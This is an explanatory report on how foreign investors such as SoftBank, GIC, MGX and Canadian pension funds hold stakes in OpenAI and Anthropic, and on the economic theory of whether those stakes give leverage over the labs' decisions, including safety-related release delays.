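# Foreign investment in US frontier AI companies as a source of influence: Japanese, Canadian and other capital outside the US and China

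## Who the investors are, how much they hold and what a stake can carry

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are San Francisco companies that train some of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. The industry calls such companies frontier labs. The chips, buildings and electricity behind their models cost far more than the labs earned in their early years, and investors made up the difference. OpenAI has raised more than $180 billion from roughly 230 investors, and Anthropic more than $130 billion from roughly 300, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a reprint of a New York Times article from September 2026. By comparison, Facebook had raised $2.4 billion when it went public in 2012.

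Much of the money invested in US frontier AI companies is American, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Silicon Valley venture capital firms. But SoftBank, a Japanese company, supplied roughly a third of what OpenAI has raised, and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, helped lead both of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2026. Canadian pension funds, Gulf state funds and Asian chipmakers have also invested. Here, "outside investors" means companies, banks, pension funds and state funds based in neither the United States nor China.

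Foreign investors' money may give them leverage, meaning the ability to change what a lab does by giving money, withholding it or attaching conditions to it. Their stakes may carry votes, board seats or access to private information, or only a share of the gains and losses.

An investor that gets a lab to buy its chips or open an office in its home country's capital city has influence, but for its own commercial ends. That tells us little about whether it could get the lab to hold back a dangerous model. Investors are also distinct from their governments, so what SoftBank can ask of OpenAI is a separate question from what the Japanese government can ask of SoftBank.

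### What an investor gets for its money

Companies raise money through equity or debt. Equity is a share of ownership, with no promise of repayment. If OpenAI failed, SoftBank could lose everything it paid for its shares. Debt is a loan that the borrower must repay on schedule, however its business does. Banks lent SoftBank $10 billion for a payment to OpenAI in April 2026, and they could demand that money back from SoftBank even if OpenAI's value collapsed.

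Owning shares can bring several rights, which can be sold separately. Cash-flow rights are a claim on the company's profits or on its sale value. Someone with 1% of the cash-flow rights in a lab that sold for $1 trillion would get about $10 billion, before any debts or prior claims. Control rights are rights to vote, appoint directors or veto decisions. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Information rights are contractual rights to see accounts, plans and other facts that the public can't. A pension fund could have a right to see a lab's quarterly accounts, for example, even if it never casts a vote. An observer seat, which lets an investor's representative attend board meetings and read the papers without voting, is mostly an information right, though the representative can also talk to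 the others at the meeting.

Financial exposure is how much an investor gains or loses when the lab's value changes. An investor can have a lot of exposure and no control. Anthropic sells one class of share, mainly to its business partners, that carries the full claim on profits but almost no voting rights.

Both labs are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI took this legal form in October 2025. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors must also consider the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. If they delayed a profitable model because they thought it unsafe,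 they would have a legal basis for the decision, and an investor could not defeat it merely by pointing to the lost revenue. But the legal form gives investors who want caution no way to make directors exercise it.

### SoftBank and MGX in OpenAI

SoftBank Group, the Tokyo technology investor that Masayoshi Son founded and still runs, began buying into OpenAI in September 2024 and put in most of its early money in 2025. At the start of April 2025, it announced an investment of up to $40 billion that valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. It planned to have co-investors provide $10 billion of that, and it paid its own part in April and December.

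SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI by February 2026, when it agreed to invest another $30 billion. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out the terms. SoftBank's board approved the deal on 20 February, and the parties signed it on 27 February. SoftBank Vision Fund 2, an investment fund within the group, would pay in three instalments of $10 billion, all at a price that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. In return, SoftBank gets preferred shares that convert automatically into common shares if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange.

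SoftBank made its follow-on investment in OpenAI on the planned dates, borrowing for the first two payments. It paid the first tranche on 1 April (*Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026), the second on 1 July (*Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026) and the last $10 billion on 1 October. Citing SoftBank's results of 10 November, the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) that SoftBank had invested a total of $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company.

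SoftBank revalues its OpenAI shares every quarter and books the change as a gain or loss. The 2026 deal implies that OpenAI is worth at least $760 billion, including SoftBank's own $30 billion investment, which makes SoftBank's 13% stake worth about $99 billion or more. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cut SoftBank's reported investment results by about $10 billion.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm founded in 2024 that focuses on AI, is the other foreign investor that has bought into OpenAI more than once. Reuters reported in October 2024 that MGX had joined a $6.6 billion funding round. A year later, it reported that MGX and SoftBank were among the buyers when OpenAI employees sold shares, also worth $6.6 billion. There is no public figure for how much MGX invested in either deal.

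### Anthropic's outside holders

Anthropic's list of investors is longer, and their stakes are smaller. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, has the best-documented position. It first invested in September 2025, in the Series F round. In February 2026, according to GIC (2026), it led the $30 billion Series G with Coatue, an American investment firm, at a valuation of $380 billion. Three months later, Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) listed GIC among that round's six co-leads, a rank below the four American firms that led it.

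The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) reports that GIC paid more than $4.5 billion over the three rounds for about 1% of Anthropic. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) retells a TechCrunch report with the same two figures. The fifteenfold return in its headline is Notable Capital's. At a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a 1% stake is worth about $15 billion, a little over three times what GIC paid.

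*‘IPO and beyond’* (Chong, 2026), published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, reports a post in which Chris Emanuel, GIC's head of technology investment, called the fund one of Anthropic's largest investors. That is a fair description among financial investors, though the American firm Iconiq invested over $6 billion. GIC's investment is small compared with those of the technology companies. The final prospectus lists stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list from October 2026, says Amazon is investing at least $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more to come, and Google is committing up to $40 billion.

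Emanuel also described a partnership that goes beyond capital, by which he meant commercial support, with GIC using its global network to help Anthropic expand.

Most of the other investors are known only by name and funding round. Anthropic listed Temasek (Singapore's other state investor), MGX, the Canadian asset manager Brookfield, the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford and NTTVC as significant investors in Series H. Preqin's *Anthropic PBC* gives NTTVC's full name as NTT Venture Capital, the venture arm of the Japanese telecoms group NTT. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix joined the same round as what Anthropic called strategic infrastructure partners. MGX had also co-led Series G, according to the Business Times. The published lists are incomplete. Anthropic's list for Series H omits the Qatar Investment Authority, but Darasha, a reporter for the Middle Eastern business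 site Zawya, says it took part in Series F, G and H.

The undisclosed stakes can't be large, though. In Series H, Anthropic sold 6.7% of the company, raising $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation. Amazon and other large cloud companies supplied $15 billion of that under earlier commitments, which left about 5.2% for everyone else, and Anthropic named about thirty other investors. It sold 7.1% of the company in Series F and 7.9% in Series G. The average participant in any of these rounds got less than 1%.

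Two Canadian pension funds also feature. The evidence is firm for Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which invests for 343,000 working and retired teachers. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised the fund, announced its investment in Anthropic's Series F, and the fund lists Anthropic in its portfolio. The fund's *Investing into the next great AI shift* presents safety as a reason to expect sales, arguing that a lab with a focus on safety is well placed to win business customers.

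The evidence is thinner for CPP Investments, which invests for the national Canada Pension Plan. BriefGlance's *CPP Investments Hits $780.7B AUM Amid Volatile Markets*, a third-party digest of the fund's results for the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, lists Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere among the fund's completed investments. It doesn't give the amount or the round of the Anthropic investment, and Anthropic did not name the fund as a Series H investor. The fund probably holds a stake, but its size is unknown.

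The newest investor is TSMC Partners, an investment subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. When Anthropic (2026) announced in November that its initial public offering (IPO) had closed, it named TSMC Partners among seven companies that bought about $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the public price of $83 a share. It did not say how much each company bought. Zinner estimates that Google bought roughly $10 billion, the chip designer AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. That leaves about $12.5 billion for Microsoft, Nvidia, Micron and TSMC Partners together, or about 0.8% of Anthropic at the offer price.

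The table lists these positions as of late November 2026. Amounts are in US dollars, and percentages are shares of the whole company.

| Investor | Country | Type of body | Lab | Round and date | Amount | Percentage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | Listed company | OpenAI | Several purchases, September 2024 to October 2026 | $64.6 billion | About 13% | SoftBank; 每日经济新闻 |
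| MGX | United Arab Emirates | State-backed investment firm | OpenAI | Funding round, October 2024; employee share sale, October 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Reuters |
| GIC | Singapore | Sovereign fund | Anthropic | Series F, September 2025; G (lead), February 2026; H (co-lead), May 2026 | Over $4.5 billion | About 1% | The Business Times |
| Temasek | Singapore | State-owned investment company | Anthropic | Series H, May 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
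| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Sovereign fund | Anthropic | Series F, G and H, September 2025 to May 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Darasha |
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | State-backed investment firm | Anthropic | Series G (co-lead), February 2026; H, May 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The Business Times; Anthropic |
| Ontario Teachers' | Canada | Pension fund | Anthropic | Series F, September 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Goodwin |
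| CPP Investments | Canada | Pension fund | Anthropic | Round not disclosed; in results for the quarter to December 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | BriefGlance |
| Brookfield | Canada | Private asset manager | Anthropic | Series H, May 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| NTTVC | Japan | Corporate venture fund | Anthropic | Series H, May 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
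| Baillie Gifford | United Kingdom | Private fund manager | Anthropic | Three rounds, September 2025 to May 2026 | $1.5 billion | Not disclosed | Faisal |
| Samsung; SK hynix | South Korea | Listed chipmakers | Anthropic | Series H, May 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| TSMC Partners | Taiwan | Subsidiary of a listed chipmaker | Anthropic | Private sale beside the IPO, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic |

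### Why a third of the money bought an eighth of OpenAI

SoftBank's $64.6 billion is 36% of the $180 billion that, according to PitchBook, OpenAI has raised, but SoftBank owns about 13% of the company. The 36% is inexact because the two dollar amounts don't count quite the same things.

The PitchBook total dates from September, before SoftBank paid its last $10 billion, and it may or may not include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. SoftBank's $64.6 billion covers everything it spent on OpenAI shares, including an undisclosed amount for shares bought from employees, which raised no money for OpenAI. PitchBook's totals are also approximate. It gives "more than $130 billion" for Anthropic, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports $141 billion from the company's own filing. Despite these problems, "roughly a third" is still a reasonable estimate of SoftBank's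 part, which drops to about 28% without the October payment and a few billion dollars of employee shares.

An investor can supply most of the cash a company has raised and still own a small share of it, because the share depends on the company's price when the investor buys. The investor's percentage is the money it pays divided by the company's value after the round, which is the value before the round plus all the new money. Suppose founders own all of a company. Ann invests $10 million when the company is worth $90 million before the round, and she gets 10%. Years later, Ben invests $100 million when it is worth $900 million before the round, and he also gets 10%. The company issues new shares to Ben, so Ann's stake shrinks to 9%, which investors call dilution. Ben has now supplied 91% of the cash the company has raised, but he owns 10% of the company.

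SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI is larger than its total investment would have bought at the most recent price, because it bought most of the stake earlier, at lower prices. Its last $30 billion went in at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, so it bought at most 30/760 of OpenAI, or 3.9%. The earlier $34.6 billion must therefore account for about nine of the thirteen percentage points, which means each early dollar bought about twice as much of the company as each later one. Across all its investments, SoftBank's average price valued OpenAI at about $500 billion.

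Much of a company belongs to shareholders who paid little or no cash for their stakes. At OpenAI, these include employees and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26% when the company reorganised in October 2025.

The effect is starker among Anthropic's investors. GIC supplied about 3% of the money Anthropic had raised before its IPO and holds about 1% of the company. Spark Capital, an American venture firm, invested $75 million in 2023, when the valuation was about $5 billion. That would have bought roughly 1.5%. Later rounds diluted the stake by half, yet the Business Times valued it at $7 billion in October 2026, or 0.7% of the company. GIC invested sixty times as much as Spark for a stake less than 1.5 times as large. Investors who bought new shares in the IPO got an even smaller stake per dollar. They paid $91.6 billion, about 35% of all the money Anthropic has raised,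 for around 6% of the company.

The size of a stake doesn't reliably determine control either. Venture firms used to take about a tenth of a start-up and a seat on its board. Accel had 11.4% of Facebook when Facebook went public, and Benchmark had 11% of Uber, each with a partner as a director. Spark has a director at Anthropic with a 0.7% stake. It led a funding round after more than twenty venture firms had turned Anthropic down, according to the New York Times article. Most foreign investors arrived later, when many others already wanted to invest.

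SoftBank's 13% stake determines its share of OpenAI's gains. Its leverage is better judged by the third of the money it provided, which roughly indicates how much OpenAI would have had to find elsewhere if SoftBank had refused. That mattered most while SoftBank still had payments to make, and it made the last agreed payment on 1 October.

### Stargate

SoftBank and MGX are also tied to OpenAI through data centres. In January 2025 OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, including $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, MGX and the American software and cloud company Oracle were to provide the first equity. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. The first site was in Abilene, Texas. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and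 SoftBank announced five more sites, which brought the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and over $400 billion of investment within three years. By then OpenAI was using the Stargate name for its whole data-centre programme, with Oracle developing some sites and SoftBank others. Plans on this scale change from quarter to quarter, and these date from September 2025. Unlike a holder of OpenAI shares, an investor in a data centre has a claim on the building, its machines and the rent that a lab pays for them. This gives the investor no vote at the lab, but it may give them a say over whether and when the lab gets its computing power.

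### Investors and their home governments

The stakes in the table belong to investors, not to their home countries, so Japan itself does not hold 13% of OpenAI. A government can get from an investor only the powers the investor has in the lab. How easily it can get them depends on who owns the investor and what the law requires its managers to do.

SoftBank is a private-sector company listed in Tokyo, and Son is its largest shareholder. The Japanese government appoints none of its directors and has no general power to tell it how to use its rights at OpenAI, though ministers can try to persuade it, as they can any large company. Brookfield has much the same relationship with the Canadian government, and Baillie Gifford with the British government. A few of the companies in the table are closer to their governments. Japanese law requires the government to keep at least a third of NTT's shares,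 and a Taiwanese government fund owns about 6% of TSMC and has a representative on its board. These holdings let officials make their views heard at the parent company, but give them much less influence over a small stake that a subsidiary holds in Anthropic.

Canada's pension funds have public origins, but the law strongly insulates them from government. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act requires CPP Investments to act in the best interests of the plan's contributors and beneficiaries, and to seek the maximum return without undue risk of loss. The federal cabinet appoints the directors, but ministers do not choose the investments. The federal government has even less say over Ontario Teachers'. The provincial government and the teachers' federation jointly choose the chair of its board and each appoint half of the other members. All board members owe their duty to the pension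 plan. A Canadian minister who wanted either fund to press Anthropic about safety would have to change the law or convince the fund that the pressure would be good for pensioners.

Governments have formal power over sovereign funds because they own them outright, but they use it in different ways. GIC manages the Singapore government's reserves under a mandate the government sets, while Temasek owns its investments and has the finance minister as its only shareholder, though TechNode Global describes both as Singapore's sovereign wealth funds. The government says it does not direct either fund's individual investment decisions, but this is a policy and gives weaker protection than the statute that covers CPP Investments. GIC's leadership also overlaps with the government's. In 2025 its chairman was Lee Hsien Loong, a former prime minister who was still in the cabinet.

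Investors in the Gulf are closer to their governments. The emir of Qatar created the Qatar Investment Authority by decree, and the governor of the central bank has served as its chairman. MGX's founding partners were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and the technology group G42. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother. If the Emirati government wanted MGX to raise something with OpenAI or Anthropic, it could do so directly through him.

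## Economic theory: when money gives power over a company

When SoftBank signed its $30 billion deal with OpenAI in February 2026, nobody could have listed every decision OpenAI would later face. A contract can fix a price, a payment date and a rule for converting shares, but it can't specify what the lab should do about a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of yet. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and much of the theory of corporate power concerns who gets to make the decisions the contract leaves open.

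### Who decides what the contract leaves out

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything else. The owner of an asset holds the residual rights. In the paper's example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so the owner of the press decides whether to print it. The second run probably goes ahead whoever owns the press, since both sides can gain from it, but a printer who owns the press can refuse and so gets a larger share of the gain.

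An investor that wants a say over unforeseen decisions therefore needs residual rights, such as votes or board seats, not just a claim on profits. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) applied this idea to a founder with no money and an investor with plenty. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also cares about other things, such as the satisfaction of running the project.

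Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, gives a numerical example. A founder has 10% of a project's cash-flow rights and gets satisfaction worth $100 from keeping it going. If continuing would lose $200, closing the project is better overall, but the founder bears only $20 of the loss and would carry on. The investor bears $180 and would close it. If continuing would lose only $80, carrying on is better overall, and the founder would do so, but the investor would still close the project. Aghion and Bolton conclude that a good contract gives the investor control in some circumstances and the founder control in others, although Vauhkonen (2002), in a comment with the same title, showed that their main result needs an extra condition. Ordinary debt has roughly this effect, because shareholders choose the board while the company pays its debts and lenders gain power if it defaults.

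An investor without control of a company can still pay for the decision it wants. In Hart's example, when the loss is $200, the founder would accept anything above $80 to close the project, and the investor would pay up to $180. An investor could in principle pay a lab to be more cautious in the same way, by offering a higher share price if it delays a release.

Hart checks the theory against Kaplan and Strömberg's study of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. The contracts allocated cash-flow rights, votes and board seats separately, and often made control and further funding depend on results. Venture capitalists took full control when a company did badly and gave up most of their control when it did very well. They also had less control in late rounds, which Hart explains by saying that a company near the end of its project needs little cash relative to its future profits.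 This reasoning fits frontier labs poorly, because their need for cash has grown from round to round. Competition among investors better explains why a late investor in a lab might get few rights.

### Knowing enough to use a right

Someone with the right to make a decision has little control over it if they can't judge the options. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a subordinate studies possible projects and recommends one to a superior. If the superior has learned enough to judge the projects, she picks the one she likes best. Otherwise she approves the recommendation, because choosing without that knowledge could turn out worse.

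A lab's managers can make most of its decisions even when its directors have all the formal authority. Suppose the directors have a 10% chance of understanding a technical question for themselves, and the managers have a 90% chance. The directors get their preferred option 10% of the time, and the managers get theirs 81% of the time (90% of the remaining 90%). In the other 9% of cases, neither group knows enough and nothing happens.

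Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent and when there are several superiors. All three conditions apply to a frontier lab, because its investors have other companies to watch, it may have to decide about a release within days, and it has hundreds of investors. Dessein's related result for start-ups, in *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances*, is that an investor gets more formal control but interferes less as the founder's information advantage grows.

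Information rights can narrow the gap, but they may also make managers more guarded. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's is better off withholding information, because a well-informed superior might overrule him. A manager whom nobody can overrule doesn't have this reason to withhold information, so a lab might talk more openly about a model's risks to an investor without a vote than to one with a veto.

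Shareholders' formal authority is narrow. Aghion and Tirole's examples of what shareholders decide are the election of directors, mergers and changes to the corporate charter. Directors and managers normally decide on product releases. An investor can still have real authority without any formal right. If SoftBank knows more than OpenAI about financing data centres, OpenAI's executives may usually take its advice on that, but they would have no similar reason to take its advice on whether a model is safe.

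### Votes that can't change a result

Even when shareholders do vote, a large holding may have no effect on the result. Suppose one block of shares has 50.1% of the votes, as the founders' share at Anthropic does in general shareholder votes, and the ordinary shares have the other 49.9%. An investor with 13% of the ordinary shares has 13% of 49.9%, or about 6.5% of the votes. A motion needs more than half the votes, so the block decides whether it passes, however the other shareholders vote.

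The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, explains that it counts "swings", the cases in which one voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. With *n* voters, there are 2^(*n*−1) possible combinations of the others, including the empty one, so a voter's index is

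swings ÷ 2^(*n*−1).

The investor with 6.5% of the votes has no swings, because any combination of other voters that includes the block has already won, and any other combination reaches at most 49.9% even after the investor joins. Its index is therefore zero. A single investor that bought all the ordinary shares would also have an index of zero.

*Don't Be a Dummy* (2010), an article on California corporate law, has a smaller example in which four shareholders own 51, 20, 19 and 10 shares. The largest shareholder has complete control. If she sells two shares to the smallest, she needs only one ally to win, but the other three can together outvote her 51 to 49.

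| Shareholder | Shares before | Index before | Shares after | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 100% | 49 | 75% |
| B | 20 | 0% | 20 | 25% |
| C | 19 | 0% | 19 | 25% |
| D | 10 | 0% | 12 | 25% |

A change of two shares out of a hundred gives B some power where it had none, although B's own holding is the same. D, with 12 shares, now has as much power as B, with 20.

When nobody has a majority, a minority shareholder can have more power than its percentage suggests. Jonathon Zytnick, a law professor at Georgetown, measured voting power at US public companies and summarised the results in *Shareholder Voting Power* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Among largest shareholders with between 25% and 30% of the stock, roughly two-thirds could swing more than 80% of possible coalitions. The size of the other large holdings mattered a great deal, so a shareholder with 22% and only scattered opponents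 may have more power than one with 35% and several large rivals. The voting power of SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI therefore depends on who holds the other votes.

The index is limited because it treats every coalition as equally likely, regardless of who the voters are or what they want. It also covers only the vote being analyzed, so an investor whose index is zero in general votes could still have a veto by contract or through a separate vote of its class of shares.

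### Speaking up and selling

A shareholder who dislikes what a company is doing can complain or sell, options the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled treating exit as generally costless and voice as typically costly, and discussed situations in which people had underrated voice. For the largest investors, exit does have a cost. If SoftBank tried to sell OpenAI shares worth about $99 billion, it would probably drive the price down long before it finished.

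A shareholder's exit also differs from a customer's because the company loses no income. The shares pass to someone else, and the company keeps the money it originally raised. *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) shows how a threat to sell can still influence managers. A large shareholder often knows things that other traders don't, so if it sells, they suspect bad news and the share price falls. This hurts managers whose pay depends on the share price, which gives them a reason to avoid decisions that would make the shareholder sell.

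The mechanism protects shareholders' financial interests, which may not include safety. If managers delayed a profitable model because they thought it was unsafe, an investor interested only in returns might pressure them to release it by threatening to sell its shares.

*The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows* finds that a shareholder's threat to sell loses credibility when the shareholder is a money manager competing for clients' capital, and that managers with more of their own money at stake use the threat more successfully. Levit (2018), in *Soft Shareholder Activism*, models investors that can't force a company to do anything and have to persuade its board or other shareholders. In his model, the threat of a public campaign makes private discussion more productive. The option to sell helps only if the investor's proposal is riskier than carrying on as before, or if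 campaigning doesn't work.

### What a lab would give up to keep an investor

Before it pays, an investor can also refuse to invest. In Grossman and Hart's model, two firms first make investments that are worth most within their relationship, and only later bargain over whatever the contract left open. By then, neither can take back what it has spent. The model is about firms that work together, but the logic also applies to an investor buying new shares. Once the lab has the cash, the investor can no longer bargain by withholding it, and its only remaining leverage is its contractual rights and its usefulness in future funding rounds.

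Even before paying, an investor can't expect a lab to give up more than replacing the money would cost. Suppose a lab worth $730 billion, the valuation at which SoftBank last agreed to buy OpenAI shares, is raising $122 billion. One investor withdraws a $10 billion commitment, and the lab finds a replacement that will pay only 90% of the original share price. To raise the same $10 billion, the lab has to issue shares that would have sold for $10 billion ÷ 0.9, or $11.1 billion, so replacing the investor costs the other owners about $1.1 billion.

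Now suppose the investor that withdraws was leading the round. A lead investor negotiates the price, and others often rely on its judgement. If its departure makes everyone else insist on a 10% discount, the lab has to issue shares worth $135.6 billion at the original price ($122 billion ÷ 0.9), which is $13.6 billion more than without the discount. The existing owners lose slightly less than that, about $11.4 billion, because the extra shares reduce the value of every share, including the new investors' shares.

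These sums cap what the lab should concede. If each month's delay to a new model cost its owners $2 billion, they would refuse even a one-month delay to keep the ordinary investor, but might accept five months to keep the lead investor. The cap applies only if the lab can raise the money elsewhere at a tolerable price. Otherwise, the lab would have to weigh the investor's demand against whatever it could no longer build. The example also assumes that the lab's real prospects haven't changed. An investor that leaves because it has found a serious problem may cause a much larger fall in price, but most of that loss is due to the problem itself.

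GIC falls somewhere between these cases. It helped lead Anthropic's Series G, so its withdrawal might have unsettled other investors in that round. But it had a smaller role in Series H, where Anthropic could probably have replaced it with little difficulty.

When other investors are waiting to buy at the same price, both the discount and the concession are zero. Spark backed Anthropic when few others would, so it was in a much stronger position to ask for a board seat than the dozens of firms that joined Series H.

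Paying in tranches lets an investor keep some bargaining power. If it pays $30 billion in three equal parts, it still has $20 billion to withhold after the first payment and $10 billion after the second. It has this power only if the contract lets it withhold payment, for example because the lab has missed a target. SoftBank's 2025 round had a condition of this kind.

Conditional tranches also expose the lab to what economists call hold-up. A lab that has spent the first payment on a half-built data centre badly needs the second, so the investor can demand better terms before paying it. Yerramilli (2011) shows that how control is allocated affects both how likely hold-up is and what each side gets when they renegotiate. Founders who can choose among investors have good reason to insist on unconditional money.

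### Why investors rarely act together

Several investors could have more power as a group. *Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance*, a study of large British companies, finds that the six largest shareholders together could have working control in almost every case. No such group could outvote a block with 50.1% of the votes, but investors could still agree to withhold new money.

But each member would rather let the others do the work. Hart describes this free-rider problem for companies with many small shareholders. Suppose ten investors each own 1% of a lab, and a $20 million campaign would raise the lab's value by $1 billion. Together they would gain $100 million. But each would gain only $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone, and each would be better off if the other nine paid.

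An agreement to withhold money also becomes harder to maintain if it lowers the price of the lab's shares, because the shares are then a better bargain for any investor that breaks the agreement. Free riding is also worse when the goal is safety, because many of the people who benefit from it own no shares in the lab and contribute nothing.

### Whether an investor would want a safer lab

An investor's leverage can help safety only if the investor values safety more than the money it would lose. Suppose that delaying a model would reduce a lab's value by $10 billion, even after counting the lawsuits and lost customers the delay might prevent, but would spare everyone else $50 billion of expected harm. The delay would be worthwhile overall, but an investor with 13% of the lab would lose $1.3 billion. If its other holdings bore 0.1% of the wider harm, the delay would save it only $50 million,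 so it would be better off financially if it pressed for release.

Some investors gain from a lab's growth beyond the return on their shares. A chipmaker such as Samsung may earn more from selling to a lab than from owning part of it, which gives the chipmaker another reason to want the lab to expand quickly.

Supporters of what the investment industry calls universal ownership reply that the largest funds own a slice of nearly everything. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies can't escape the damage that one of them does to the rest. Suppose such a fund owns 0.1% of the lab and bears 0.2% of the wider harm. The delay costs it $10 million and saves it $100 million, so it should favour the delay on purely financial grounds. In general, an owner with a share *s* of the lab and a share *w* of the wider harm gains from a precaution when

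*w* × harm avoided > *s* × cost to the lab.

The 13% investor would need the harm avoided to be more than 130 times the cost, while the broad fund would need it to be only half the cost.

The argument is broader for state-backed investors because a government also bears harms that don't appear in a portfolio, such as illness, unemployment or threats to national security. Its sovereign fund could take these into account. Owning shares in several labs may also change an investor's interests. MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gains little when one just takes customers from the other, and it has less reason than SoftBank to want OpenAI to win a race.

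The argument is sound within its limits, but it is weakest for the investors with the most leverage. A fund with a small stake in the lab is more willing to accept the cost of caution, but it usually has less power to demand it. The fund's managers may also have a legal duty to seek returns, or may judge their own success over a few years, while the worst harms could come later. Governments may want faster AI development for their own industries. If a rival lab would release a similar model a week later, a delay at one lab avoids little harm but costs its owners just as much.

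### What the evidence should look like if the theory is right

The theory gives several predictions about frontier labs and their investors:

- Investors should get most of their concessions before they pay. SoftBank's leverage over OpenAI should have fallen after its last agreed payment, unless OpenAI expects to need it again.
- Investors that arrived when few others were interested should have more rights for each dollar than those that joined crowded rounds. Lead investors should get more than followers.
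- Influence should grow when a lab runs short of cash or comes close to breaking the terms of a loan, whatever the size of the investor's stake.
- Investors should have more success with subjects they understand, such as financing, share listings and data centres, than with the training or testing of models.
- Most demands should serve the investor's own returns. Requests about safety should concentrate on harms that would cost the lab money, such as lawsuits or a ban. Broader requests should come mainly from diversified funds with small stakes, and labs should usually be able to turn them down.

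It would count heavily against the theory if a late investor with 1% of a lab and no vote persuaded it to hold back a profitable model that posed little risk to the lab itself.

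## Charters and prospectuses: the votes, seats and information shareholders get

If the theory is right, investors who bought into a lab late, when many others wanted to buy, should have few rights. Anthropic's stock market listing makes it possible to check this, because a company that sells shares to the American public must publish its charter and its most important contracts. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and its final prospectus in November. OpenAI is harder to check because the evidence on SoftBank's rights there comes mostly from OpenAI's own statements, two state attorneys general and the press.

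### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has split the usual shareholder rights among five classes of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains each class.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
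| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The founders' single share lets them decide almost everything that Anthropic puts to a general vote, including who fills three of the seven board seats. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute that share's voting power. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic warns buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect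 the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

If GIC's 1% of Anthropic is in Class A shares, it carries about 0.75% of the general vote. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up together own about a third of the company in non-voting Class N shares, so Class A makes up at most two-thirds. GIC would then own about 1.5% of Class A, which as a whole has 49.9% of the general vote. The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares in addition to their special share. Together, these Class A shares add roughly 7% of the general vote and bring the founders' total to about 57%.

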